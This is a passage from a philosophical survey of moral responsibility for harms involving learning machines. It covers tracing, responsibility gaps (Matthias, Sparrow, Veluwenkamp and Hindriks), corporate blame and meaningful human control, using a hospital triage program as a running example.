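A fifteen-year-old could be expected to see that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Fischer and Tognazzini think that is enough for responsibility, even though he could not be expected to foresee the firings under either of the more detailed descriptions. Someone who gets drunk does not know in detail what they will do either.

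This seems to make people responsible for too much, since everyone can foresee that they will offend somebody someday. Fischer and Tognazzini accept that people may be responsible for such offences, but say they may not be blameworthy for them. They leave open what someone has to know to be blameworthy.

Vargas's other cases are less convincing. Britney's disastrous wedding in Las Vegas leaves her disposed to accept a proposal from any attractive professional dancer, and she later accepts one. She does not seem responsible if she could not have refused, and if she could have, her responsibility need not be traced to an earlier choice. Paulina freezes in terror when an alligator approaches her small son in a Florida park. Fischer and Tognazzini would excuse her, but say that anyone who holds her responsible must be thinking that she should have found out about Florida's wildlife. Nobody would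 hold her responsible if the alligator had escaped from a zoo in Manhattan.

Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his four-year-old niece in the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. He could not have known that he would drop her, but he should have known that he might. Fischer and Tognazzini trace his responsibility to the throw. They add that a mere possibility of harm would not be enough, but they do not say how likely the harm has to be.

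Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, thinks their answer about Jeff works only because Jeff decided to become a jerk. He imagines Greg, who at a new school gradually picks up the sneers of the popular children without deciding to. Greg stops sneering after college, but by then he can no longer see the interests of people he looks down on as reasons for anything. Years later he recommends far more layoffs than his bosses expected, in the hope of a slightly larger bonus. Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life and finds none at which Greg should have foreseen the risk of causing such hardship. Shabo suggests keeping the foreseeability requirement for cases like drunk driving and dropping it for some cases where people form their characters over many years, though he is not sure this compromise will work.

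### Whether the earlier fault is all there is to blame

Some philosophers think we can blame Max without tracing. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) attributes to Matt King the view that recklessness or negligence fully explains the responsibility of people like Max. Max was reckless if he knew the risk he was taking when he drank, and negligent if he did not know but should have. *Responsibility, Tracing, and Consequences* (Khoury 2012) goes further and denies that people are ever blameworthy for the consequences of their acts. For Khoury, the consequences matter only as evidence of the person's attitude when acting, so Max is no more blameworthy than the friend who got home safely.

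Agule sets out what tracing adds.

| | Drinking | Driving while drunk | The child's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without tracing** | Max's act | A result of the drinking | A result of the drinking |
| **With tracing** | Max's act | A result of the drinking, and also an act for which Max is responsible | A result of both acts |

Agule thinks this addition is a mistake. A surgeon who competently performs a justified operation may feel a special regret if the patient dies, but she is not to blame. In his view, responsibility for a wrongful act can make a person blameworthy, while bad consequences can only make an already blameworthy person more so.

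His test cases resemble the story of Odysseus, who had his men tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. Suppose a man needs an urgent operation and accepts an anaesthetic, knowing that he may well behave badly as it wears off. He wakes up still drugged and insults the nurses. He gave up control freely and could foresee the result, so a tracing principle implies that he is responsible for the insults as acts, and therefore blameworthy. But he seems merely unlucky. Perhaps he owes the nurses an apology, but it would be unfair to resent him.

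The best answer draws on Fischer and Tognazzini's distinction between being responsible and being blameworthy. The drugged patient is responsible for the insults but not to blame, because he had good reason to accept the anaesthetic, whereas Max had no good reason to get drunk before driving. Blame for the later act now depends on whether the earlier choice was wrong, which is a large concession to the sceptics, but we can still blame Max for driving as well as for drinking. Shabo objects that Khoury's definition of consequences excludes a drunk person's decision to drive, which a theory of responsibility has to cover.

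This dispute matters less for machines than for people. On either view, the program's ranking is not an act of the managers. If they are responsible for it, that is because of something they did earlier. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks rely on this when they argue that people can be indirectly to blame for what a machine does. Tracing in the full sense applies to the nurse, whose own later decisions may be worse if she has stopped thinking about the list.

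### People who buy, configure, deploy or update a system

The people behind the triage program made their choices at different times, and each could foresee different things.

The manager who bought the program could have asked the vendor how it performed on patients like the hospital's own. If she never asked, her position is like Paulina's, assuming Paulina should have read about Florida. If she asked and the vendor gave her false figures, responsibility traces back to the vendor instead.

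Raising the threshold means that fewer patients count as urgent, and some of those left out will be in danger. Whoever set the threshold could foresee this kind of error without understanding the program, but could not foresee errors in the scores in the same way.

The head of the department decided when to start using the program and how many nurses would be on duty. She could foresee that a nurse with forty people waiting would have no time to question the ranking. Agule's point about drunk drivers applies to the department head too, because foreseeing that the nurse will be unable to check the ranking is different from foreseeing that the nurse will follow it anyway. In a crowded department, though, it is hard to see what else the nurse would do.

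If the vendor releases an update that gives less weight to age, its engineers can foresee that some older patients will move down the list. Managers who knew nothing about the change could not foresee this, like a driver taking a new medicine whose side effects nobody mentioned. But if the managers agreed to automatic updates without asking to be notified of changes, their responsibility may trace back to that agreement.

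Tracing responsibility in these ways does not depend on who owns the system. A contractor paid to set the threshold can be responsible for the result, while an owner who took no part in any of these choices cannot be responsible in this way. Someone who later buys the hospital did not choose the program, but does choose to keep using it.

The earlier act may also be an omission. Angela Smith, who defends the unified account of responsibility, describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. She did not choose to forget, but she thinks she is responsible because forgetting reflects how much she cares. Fischer and Tognazzini trace her responsibility to earlier failures, such as not putting the date on her calendar. Similarly, managers would be responsible for not knowing about an error if they had never arranged for anyone to compare the rankings with what happened to the patients.

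Greg's case is harder to apply. Suppose that over three years the nurses gradually stop looking up from the list. None of them ever decided to, and perhaps there was no day on which any of them should have seen where it was leading. If Shabo's compromise is right, they could be to blame for missing a patient who has turned grey, even though that blame can't be traced back to a clear starting point. Their managers may have less excuse, since anyone responsible for a department over several years can be expected to watch for habits like this.

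### Whether this patient's death was foreseeable enough

The managers could foresee that the program would misrank some patients. On Fischer and Tognazzini's view, they did not need to know which patients, or when, to be responsible. But that prediction is so general that it would apply to any method of triage.

Suppose the department sees 50,000 patients a year. Nurses working alone rank one patient in 500 dangerously low, and the program does so for one in 1,000. The managers can expect about 50 dangerous errors a year with the program and 100 without it. They can be far more confident that an error will happen than Max could be that he would hit someone on one drive home. Yet if the figures are sound and there was no better option, they did nothing wrong by adopting the program. The fact that errors were foreseeable is therefore not enough to make them blameworthy.

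Perhaps the nurses would have correctly ranked the patient who died. Even so, the managers could truthfully tell his family that his risk of a dangerous error when he arrived was half what it would have been without the program. They would be in much the same position as Agule's surgeon.

Now suppose that in March the nurses report a specific fault. Some heart drugs keep the pulse slow even when a patient is bleeding, so the program ranks these patients too low. The managers could have told the nurses to check everyone who takes such a drug, but they do nothing. In June a man on one of these drugs bleeds internally, waits near the bottom of the list and dies. The managers did not foresee this man's death, but they are blameworthy for it because they could foresee that someone would die in this way and had no good reason to leave the fault alone.

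If the man had died because a faulty monitor sent the program another patient's blood pressure, the managers would still be at fault for ignoring the nurses, but his death would not trace back to their fault. The description "Some patients will be misranked" is too broad because it covers both deaths. The description has to include how the harm comes about, as Fischer and Tognazzini's description does in saying that Jeff will treat people badly because of his jerky character.

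### Harms that nobody foresaw

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) considers harms that people failed to foresee despite being careful. In one example, David manages a care home where robots help residents stand up. Specialists in ageing and physical therapy helped develop the robots, which adapt their pressure and speed to each person. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The robot pulls him too hard and fast, badly hurting his shoulders and wrists.

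Porter treats the use of such a robot as delegation. People who delegate a task remain responsible for the results, even though they no longer control or know how the robot carries it out. They include those who delegate on the spot, such as David, and those who designed the robot and approved it for this use. Porter says the harm is attributable to all of them, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's sense that they are open to moral appraisal for it. This does not imply that the robot's movement expressed David's values, which is what Watson means by attributability.

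Porter thinks people who are responsible in this way are also blameworthy if they were negligent, or if their purpose in delegating did not justify the risk. David wanted to help the residents and spare his staff heavy lifting, so he is probably not blameworthy. Porter's example of Jacinta is less clear. Her self-driving car takes a detour to avoid traffic on the way to the supermarket and hits a child, after giving her too little time to take over. A quicker trip to the shops is a weaker reason for exposing other people to risk, although the car's designers might have had a better one, such as making the roads safer overall.

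This account drops foreseeability as a condition for attributing the harm, but it judges blame largely by whether the earlier decision was justified. Porter is close to Agule on that point. Including the designers also guards against unfairly blaming operators. Porter, Ryan and colleagues warn that keeping a person in charge of each decision can leave the nearest operator with the blame for malfunctions she could barely control or know about. The triage nurse could easily be blamed in this way.

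### Giving up control for personal benefit

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes a rule for cases in which nobody seems to be responsible because nobody had enough control over a bad outcome. Responsibility should go primarily to people who meet two conditions:

- They intentionally and voluntarily exercised "prerequisite control", meaning that their use of it caused the present situation to be uncontrolled.
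- They expected to benefit personally when they did so.

Gong argues that, in theory, at least one person in every responsibility gap meets both conditions, so every gap can be closed. Max meets them if he drank for pleasure. So do managers who replaced the nurses' judgement with the program in the hope of a bonus, and a vendor's founders who kept the program's workings secret to protect their profits.

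Some work in game theory supports part of this claim. In an example from *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference because the chair never assigned it to anyone. No reviewer is accountable for the failure, and the chair is responsible for that gap. The earlier *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) considers a series of such gaps in games where players take turns. If nobody is responsible for an outcome, someone may be responsible for that gap, or for the lack of anyone responsible for the gap, and so on. The paper shows that following this series far enough always leads to someone who is responsible.

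But in these models, being responsible largely means having been able to prevent something, and the models list every player and move in advance. The chair need not have expected any benefit. The result therefore does not show that someone always meets both of Gong's conditions.

There also seem to be cases in which nobody meets the conditions for tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. If the nurses' attention fades over three years, control disappears without anyone intentionally giving it up. The volunteers who made the Tornado Cash programs unalterable gave up control intentionally, but any who acted only from a belief in financial privacy and expected no personal benefit would fail the benefit condition, even though they helped to remove the same control as those who hoped to profit.

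People who are not to blame can also meet Gong's conditions. Agule's surgical patient voluntarily gave up control of his behaviour and expected a large personal benefit, his recovery. As stated, the conditions do not require that he did anything wrong or could have foreseen the insults.

Benefit seems to be a poor ground for blame in general. Suppose two managers ignore the same warning about heart drugs, one to protect her bonus and the other because she believes that any delay to the program would harm patients. The first manager's conduct may be worse, because she was willing to risk a patient's safety for money. But the second manager also ignored a warning she should have acted on, and a harmed patient's family could rightly blame her even though she expected no personal benefit. Conversely, being paid for a justified operation does not make a surgeon blameworthy if the patient dies.

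Benefit could more easily support a duty to pay. If a company keeps the profits from a risky activity, it seems unfair to leave the losses with the people it injures, even if it took every reasonable precaution. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* notes that the law often does not recognise benefit as a ground of liability, though some strict liability arguably rests partly on it. Such a duty would not require wrongdoing, so the vendor of a well-tested triage program could owe the dead patient's family money without owing them an admission of guilt.

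## The argument that no one is responsible for what a learning machine does

If managers ignore a warning about the triage program and a patient dies as a result, we can trace responsibility for the death to them. But suppose the managers, the vendor and the nurse all took reasonable care, and the program still ranked the patient too low because of something it had learned from old records. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would make cases like this common, and that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

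### How makers and operators lose control

Matthias begins with ordinary objects. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. For a more complicated machine, the manual describes what the machine will do. This gives the operator control over it, and responsibility passes to the operator at the same time.

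He thinks that this arrangement fails for learning machines. His argument has five steps, although he mostly takes it for granted that a machine cannot bear responsibility:

1. People are responsible for a result only if they know the relevant facts and have control over the result.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it learns to do.
3. So they are not responsible for harm that comes from what it has learned.
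4. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
5. So no one is responsible for the harm.

Most of the paper defends the claim about prediction and control. A conventional programmer writes every instruction, so anyone can inspect the program and find a mistake. An expert system draws conclusions from stored rules. Its programmer may not know the order in which it will apply them, but she can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers that nobody can read as rules, so its maker can only test it to see what it does. Some machines keep learning by trial and error while in use, and they have to make mistakes to improve. In genetic programming, where a computer simulates evolution to produce new software, the maker does not even write the program.

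Matthias describes a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have predicted this wait. In another of his examples, a robot dog learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

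The triage program is opaque in the way Matthias describes, but it does not learn while in use. The vendor finished training it before delivery, and it stays the same until the next update. Hospital staff can therefore test the version that will rank their patients, though they cannot test every combination of symptoms.

It is not always a problem if no one is responsible. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, the vehicle falls into a hole, and everyone accepts that this was an accident. So the five steps establish a responsibility gap only if we add that someone ought to be to blame. Matthias thinks that when a machine has learned to do harm, neither blaming the operator nor treating the harm as an accident satisfies our sense of justice. He says much more about why blaming the operator would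 be unjust than about why we should not call the harm an accident.

Matthias thinks we need these machines for tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis, so he does not conclude that we should stop using them. He wants us to find a new way of dealing with the gap in morality and law. Nearly twenty years later, The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

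### Sparrow's search for someone to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible for this war crime and considers three candidates:

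- **The programmers.** They are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts the same view of existing autonomous weapons. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choice.
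- **The machine.** Sparrow thinks that anything morally responsible must be open to punishment, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy. A machine that could suffer in this way would matter morally as much as a human soldier, so there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a gun makes real decisions, so the adults who gave the orders do not fully control what happens, but the child does not understand enough to be responsible. Sparrow thinks that autonomous weapons will be in the same position for the foreseeable future. He also holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for each death in it, because we owe our enemies at least that much respect. Unlike Matthias, he concludes that it would be wrong to use the machines.

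Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects combat to become too fast for this. He also points out that a pilot may have to rely on a computer to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The pilot makes the final decision, but that decision is only as good as the computer's information. The triage nurse depends on the program's ranking in a similar way.

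The comparison with parents is weaker for the triage program, because a vendor that can still update it is more like the parent of a child who lives at home.

Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, rejects the premise that a machine cannot be responsible. He argues that engineers will one day be able to build military robots that respond to moral considerations and to human blame, and that they should try to do so. Punishing such a robot could then make sense. Even if he is right about the future, his argument does not apply to machines that lack these capacities, which are the ones that worry Matthias.

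### Carelessness and command

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that the ordinary ideas of negligence and recklessness already cover harm caused by machines. Someone can be responsible, they say, even if nobody could predict what the machine would do. People who release an unpredictable machine usually know that it is unpredictable, so releasing it may be reckless or negligent. The maker of the robot dog may not have foreseen that it would learn to gallop, but anyone who lets a robot experiment with ways of moving around a home should think about children, and could limit its speed.

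This reply does not cover people who took proper care. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would wrongly diagnose some healthy people. A patient who receives a false diagnosis may suffer badly, but the designers seem neither negligent nor reckless.

A second difficulty is that the fault may be far smaller than the harm. Da Silva (2024) reports in *Responsibility Gaps* that Köhler and his colleagues themselves count it as a gap when people are to blame, but less than seems fitting. An engineer who skips one routine check may deserve some blame, but perhaps not as much as forty deaths seem to call for. Köhler and his colleagues could answer that whether a careless driver hurts anyone also depends on luck, and people still hold careless drivers responsible.

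Johannes Himmelreich argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), he rejects Sparrow's premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. An officer who can launch the aircraft or keep it on the ground affects whether the soldiers die, even if she does not choose the targets. Officers have the same sort of control over human troops, who also make their own decisions.

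Sparrow could accept this and say that it gives the officer only causal control. Human troops can understand why they must not shoot prisoners. If a soldier shoots one against orders, we blame him first, and blame the officer only if she trained him badly or ignored signs of trouble. An officer who had good reason to trust the machine seems no more to blame than an officer whose well-trained soldier suddenly commits murder. So Himmelreich shows that command can make someone responsible, but to judge a particular commander we still have to know what she knew.

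### Whether it matters that nobody is to blame

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap. He thinks people who see one focus too much on accountability and overlook other ways to respond to a harm. For example, someone may be able to give reasons for what happened even if no one deserves blame. This is an objection to the conclusion that no one is responsible, since "responsible" has more than one meaning.

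Da Silva replies that an explanation may not meet the need for redress. The dead patient's family could learn exactly how the program works and still think that somebody had wronged them. Opaque programs also make explanations harder to give. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of gap:

- A culpability gap, in which nobody is open to legitimate blame for a harm.
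- A moral accountability gap, in which people become less able to explain their actions to one another, like a doctor who cannot give the reasons for her diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision.
- An active responsibility gap, in which the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

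They think meeting one need can leave the others unmet. Da Silva thinks it is confusing to call all four "responsibility gaps", because they have different causes and need different solutions.

Peter Königs raises two other challenges in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He argues that believers in gaps have not said clearly when one occurs or shown why it would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do give reasons to worry about gaps. People who expect to escape blame have less incentive to make a system safe, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and angry people may look for a scapegoat. But fines and compensation schemes could deal with much of this without anyone being to blame, so these reasons support changing the law more than searching for a guilty person.

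Bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn, and some people dismiss the gap created by learning machines for that reason. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree about the history but do not think it makes the gaps harmless. They add that artificial intelligence makes it even harder for individuals to foresee and control what happens.

People may also disagree about responsibility gaps because they disagree about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, distinguish two views. On the first, a person's control and knowledge settle whether they are responsible, and our practices of blame should follow those facts. On the second, which derives from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), to be responsible is to be someone towards whom attitudes such as resentment are fitting, and our practices explain responsibility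 rather than follow from it. Oimann and Tollon found no writers who believed in responsibility gaps and held the second view. Matthias and Sparrow's argument is therefore only as strong as the assumption that control and knowledge settle who is responsible. But a theory that starts from our practices still has to say when blame is fitting, because toddlers would not become responsible if most people began to blame them.

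### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control. He uses an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to shrug and walk away. Kiener thinks that the parents have a right to ask him what happened, and that he has a duty to tell them, even if all he can say is that he did his best and could not have stopped. According to Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

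- The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- The person had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

Neither condition mentions fault, so Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. If a self-driving lorry killed the child, every engineer, tester, regulator and user who contributed to the accident and had such a duty would be answerable. Their number would not excuse any of them, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. Someone who only designed a backup system that never came into operation would not be answerable, because they did not cause the accident. Kiener concludes that there is too much responsibility for what machines do, rather than too little.

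Shoemaker, who separates answerability from attributability and accountability, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident did not reflect the driver's judgement. Even if Kiener is right that the driver is answerable, Matthias and Sparrow are mainly worried about blame, and meeting Kiener's conditions does not make anyone blameworthy. A bereaved family might hear explanations from thirty people who all acted properly. That is better than no explanation, and it may be all that anyone owes them, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a wrong has gone unpunished.

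In a later book, Kiener (2025) also defends a power to take responsibility. He thinks people can make themselves answerable for a harm by declaring that they will answer for it, just as they can give permission by saying so, but that they cannot make themselves blameworthy this way. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had proposed that a commander accept blame in advance for whatever her robots do. But blame implies fault, so her declaration is unnecessary if she was at fault and cannot make her blameworthy if she was not. A power to take responsibility closes a gap only if someone chooses to use it.

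*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a chatbot can create a responsibility gap by what it asserts or promises, even if it does no harm. These replies may not address that problem. If a hospital's chatbot promises a patient an appointment on Tuesday, the patient seems entitled to one, but no human made the promise. According to the paper, treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy does not solve this. However, it seems the hospital could announce in advance that it will keep any promise its chatbot makes.

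### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps, and that the real problem is the risk that machines pose. They developed the argument further in a paper of 2024. There, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a responsibility gap exists exactly if two things are true:

- An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
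- No human being can be blamed for it.

They think this idea is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone. Blame therefore cannot be fitting when no human can be blamed, unless the artificial agent can itself be blamed, and then there is no gap.

A believer in gaps can avoid this objection by changing the definition. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility our theories let us assign and the amount our strong intuitions demand. This definition is coherent, because intuitions can be wrong. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks then have to show that the intuitions are wrong, and they make two points to do so.

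Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's no-blame point is that something terrible can happen without anyone being to blame, because everyone involved may have a justification, an excuse or an exemption. Their indirect-blame point is that the people to blame, if there are any, may be far from the scene. For example, someone who sabotages a car is to blame for the crash even though another person was driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call people who design, make, maintain or regulate an artificial agent its enablers, and people who take part directly in its decisions its operators. A fully autonomous car has no operator, but if its engineers' negligence causes a crash, they are indirectly to blame.

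They use the point about indirect blame to answer the fear that powerful people will use machines to escape blame. Anyone who sets up a machine to do wrong in order to avoid blame is to blame for setting it up.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think many people find responsibility gaps plausible because they compare machines with the wrong thing. Sparrow says a human who bombed the surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge. But if a machine lacks moral control, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think we should compare it to a young child, and we do not think blame is missing when a toddler breaks something. Sparrow also compares machines to children, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Child soldiers horrify him because children kill and nobody is responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can reply that the adults who armed the children are to blame.

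A machine may be too dangerous to use even when no one is to blame for what it does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that an agent has a control gap if and only if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. A machine emulates moral control if it behaves as though it recognised moral reasons and acted on them, whether or not it does. People can have control gaps too. For example, a drunk driver can still move a car but is much worse at noticing and avoiding pedestrians than a driver should be.

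They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, while a careful driver who hits someone because the sun is in her eyes does not. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had similarly argued that the main moral question about military robots is whether they distribute risk fairly. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, because we forgive some weaknesses that people cannot help. So a triage program could make fewer mistakes than nurses and still have a control gap.

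According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, moral agents have a duty to make sure they have enough moral control, and a machine's enablers have a duty to make sure it has or emulates enough. This is a second-order duty, a duty to put an agent in a position to meet its other obligations. People can violate it before anything goes wrong. For example, the triage program's fault with heart drugs is a control gap even before it affects any patient. The hospital's managers are among the enablers because they configure the program and decide how the staff will use it. An owner who did neither would not be an enabler just by owning the program.

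Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also claim that if a machine has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. This seems too strong. Suppose the vendor ran every reasonable test, and the fault with heart drugs was discovered only after three deaths. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that blameless accidents fall within acceptable risk, but most people would call the program unacceptably dangerous, whether or not anyone could have known about the fault. If most people are right, a machine can have a control gap that is nobody's fault, so finding one does not settle whether anyone is to blame.

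### How to close a control gap

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap. Two increase the moral control the agent has or emulates, and the other two reduce the risk, so that the agent needs less moral control. Their examples include drones that must stay away from built-up areas and trading software with fixed limits on financial risk. The table applies the four methods to the triage program.

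| Method | What it does | For the triage program |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Gives the agent the capacity to recognise and act on moral reasons | Not possible with the program as it is |
| Meaningful human control | Lets people correct the machine in the light of moral reasons | Nurses learn where the program fails and have time to reorder the list |
| Safety engineering | Adds barriers that prevent harm or limit it | An alarm sounds if a waiting patient's blood pressure drops |
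| Social control | Restricts where and how the agent may operate | A regulator allows the program only for adults |

An alarm or an age limit can make patients safer without anyone understanding how the program reaches its scores, but neither helps settle who is to blame for a death that has already happened.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp 2025) keeps these questions apart by replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to find out who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed. This is a change from the 2024 paper, which set aside the difficulty of finding out who is to blame because a responsibility gap was supposed to be something deeper.

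The two problems can occur separately. Suppose an update makes the triage program worse, and nobody kept a record of who approved it. Someone may well be to blame, but the family cannot find out who. Better records would prevent this in future. Now suppose the records are perfect, but the nurses notice a fault every night that only the vendor's engineers can correct. The remedy would be to give the nurses more control or to make the engineers respond to them.

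### When a company does wrong and no member is to blame

Philosophers discussed similar gaps in responsibility within organisations before most of them took an interest in learning machines. Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) begins with a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found the company extremely careless about checks and management. Many people had each done something slightly wrong, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to justify a penalty that matched the disaster.

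In another of Pettit's cases, a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm is considering a pay cut to fund a safety measure. The firm will impose the cut if a majority says yes to each of three questions.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the cut bearable? | Supports the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | No | No |
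| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes | The firm imposes it |

All three committee members oppose the cut, yet the firm imposes it. An employee who feels wronged will find no one on the committee who wanted it.

David Copp and Pettit conclude from cases like these that an organisation can itself be to blame, which would close the gap. Copp begins by supposing that it cannot be, then describes a wrong for which every member has an excuse or a justification. He finds it implausible that no one is to blame, so he concludes that the organisation must be a moral agent.

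Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that Copp ignores exemptions. If a company responded only to its own interests and never to moral reasons, it would not become a moral agent just because we strongly wished to blame someone. They also note that the same argument would make machines moral agents. Copp could begin by supposing that the bombing aircraft is not a moral agent, find that every human being has an excuse, and conclude that the aircraft is to blame. People who accept this argument for companies but not for aircraft probably do so because they already found it more plausible that companies are moral agents.

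There are good grounds for that difference. A company makes decisions through people who understand moral reasons, and they can change its rules when someone shows them that the rules are unfair. No part of the triage program understands a complaint. But Sparrow's reason for excluding machines, that they cannot suffer, would exclude companies too. If a court fines the ferry company, shareholders lose money and sailors may lose their jobs, including many who did nothing wrong, but the company itself feels nothing. Anyone who thinks companies can be to blame therefore needs a different reason for excluding machines. The obvious one is that machines cannot recognise moral reasons and act on them. That test might allow blame for a future machine, and it might also rule out blaming a company whose managers had organised it to ignore every complaint.

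The philosopher Christian List would let powerful companies operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to bear responsibility for what they do. He suggests a similar rule for machines, but would accept a legal representative who takes responsibility on the machine's behalf. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a representative gives people someone to hold responsible but does not make the machine safer.

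A hospital is an organisation too, so it may be to blame for the patient's death even if none of its staff are. Suppose a technician filed a report about the program under the wrong heading, a clerk closed it too early, and a manager only skimmed the monthly summary. Perhaps none of these lapses is serious enough to make anyone blameworthy for a death, but on Pettit's view the hospital could still be blameworthy. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would first ask whose job it was to get such reports to someone who could act on them. If that person neglected the job, they are indirectly to blame, and we may not need to blame the hospital as well. On either view, the blame depends on how the hospital handled warnings, and would be the same if it had rented the program and the servers.

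## Meaningful human control over machines

Meaningful human control is one way to close a control gap. The phrase began as a demand about weapons, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. A year later it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It has never become part of international humanitarian law, and it has no universally accepted definition.

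Most people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" agree that it requires more than a human's presence. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack, but he may know nothing about the targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define what he lacks by adapting guidance control, which a person has when an act comes from the person's own reasons-responsive mechanism, to systems of people and machines. They derive a tracking condition for these systems from reasons-responsiveness and a tracing condition from mechanism ownership.

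### Whether the machine follows human reasons

A reasons-responsive mechanism can lead to a different act if there is good enough reason for one. The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar "what if" test to define knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account, a person knows something if four things hold:

- It is true.
- The person believes it.
- If it were not true, the person would not believe it.
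- If it were true in slightly different circumstances, the person would still believe it.

Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leave to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and well grounded, but it is not knowledge. You would have believed the same thing if he had lost, so in Nozick's terms your belief did not track the truth.

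Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this test to machines. In their example, a program is trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolves in the training photographs stand in snow and the huskies do not, so the program learns to detect snow.

| Photograph | Program's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Yes |
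| Husky in snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | No |

The program will score well as long as the test photographs resemble the training photographs, but it does not track wolves, because it would still have answered "wolf" if the animal in the snow had been a husky.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans. The system must detect the facts that matter and act on them as those people's reasons require. If a commander would call off an attack because children are near the target, the weapon must be able to detect children and must hold its fire when it does.

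The triage program could fail in the same way as the wolf detector. Suppose its training records came from a hospital where nearly all the sickest patients arrived by ambulance. The program might learn to rank ambulance patients highly and do well in tests, but then put a man with a heart attack near the bottom of the list because his wife drove him in. It would be responding to how he arrived instead of to the heart attack, which is the nurses' reason to hurry.

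The tracking condition is stricter in one respect than Fischer and Ravizza's test for people. A nurse who responds only when a patient collapses can pass their test, but a program that moved patients up the list only when they collapsed would not track the nurses' reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the right response across a wide range of situations, although they accept that someone has to decide how reliable a system must be for each purpose.

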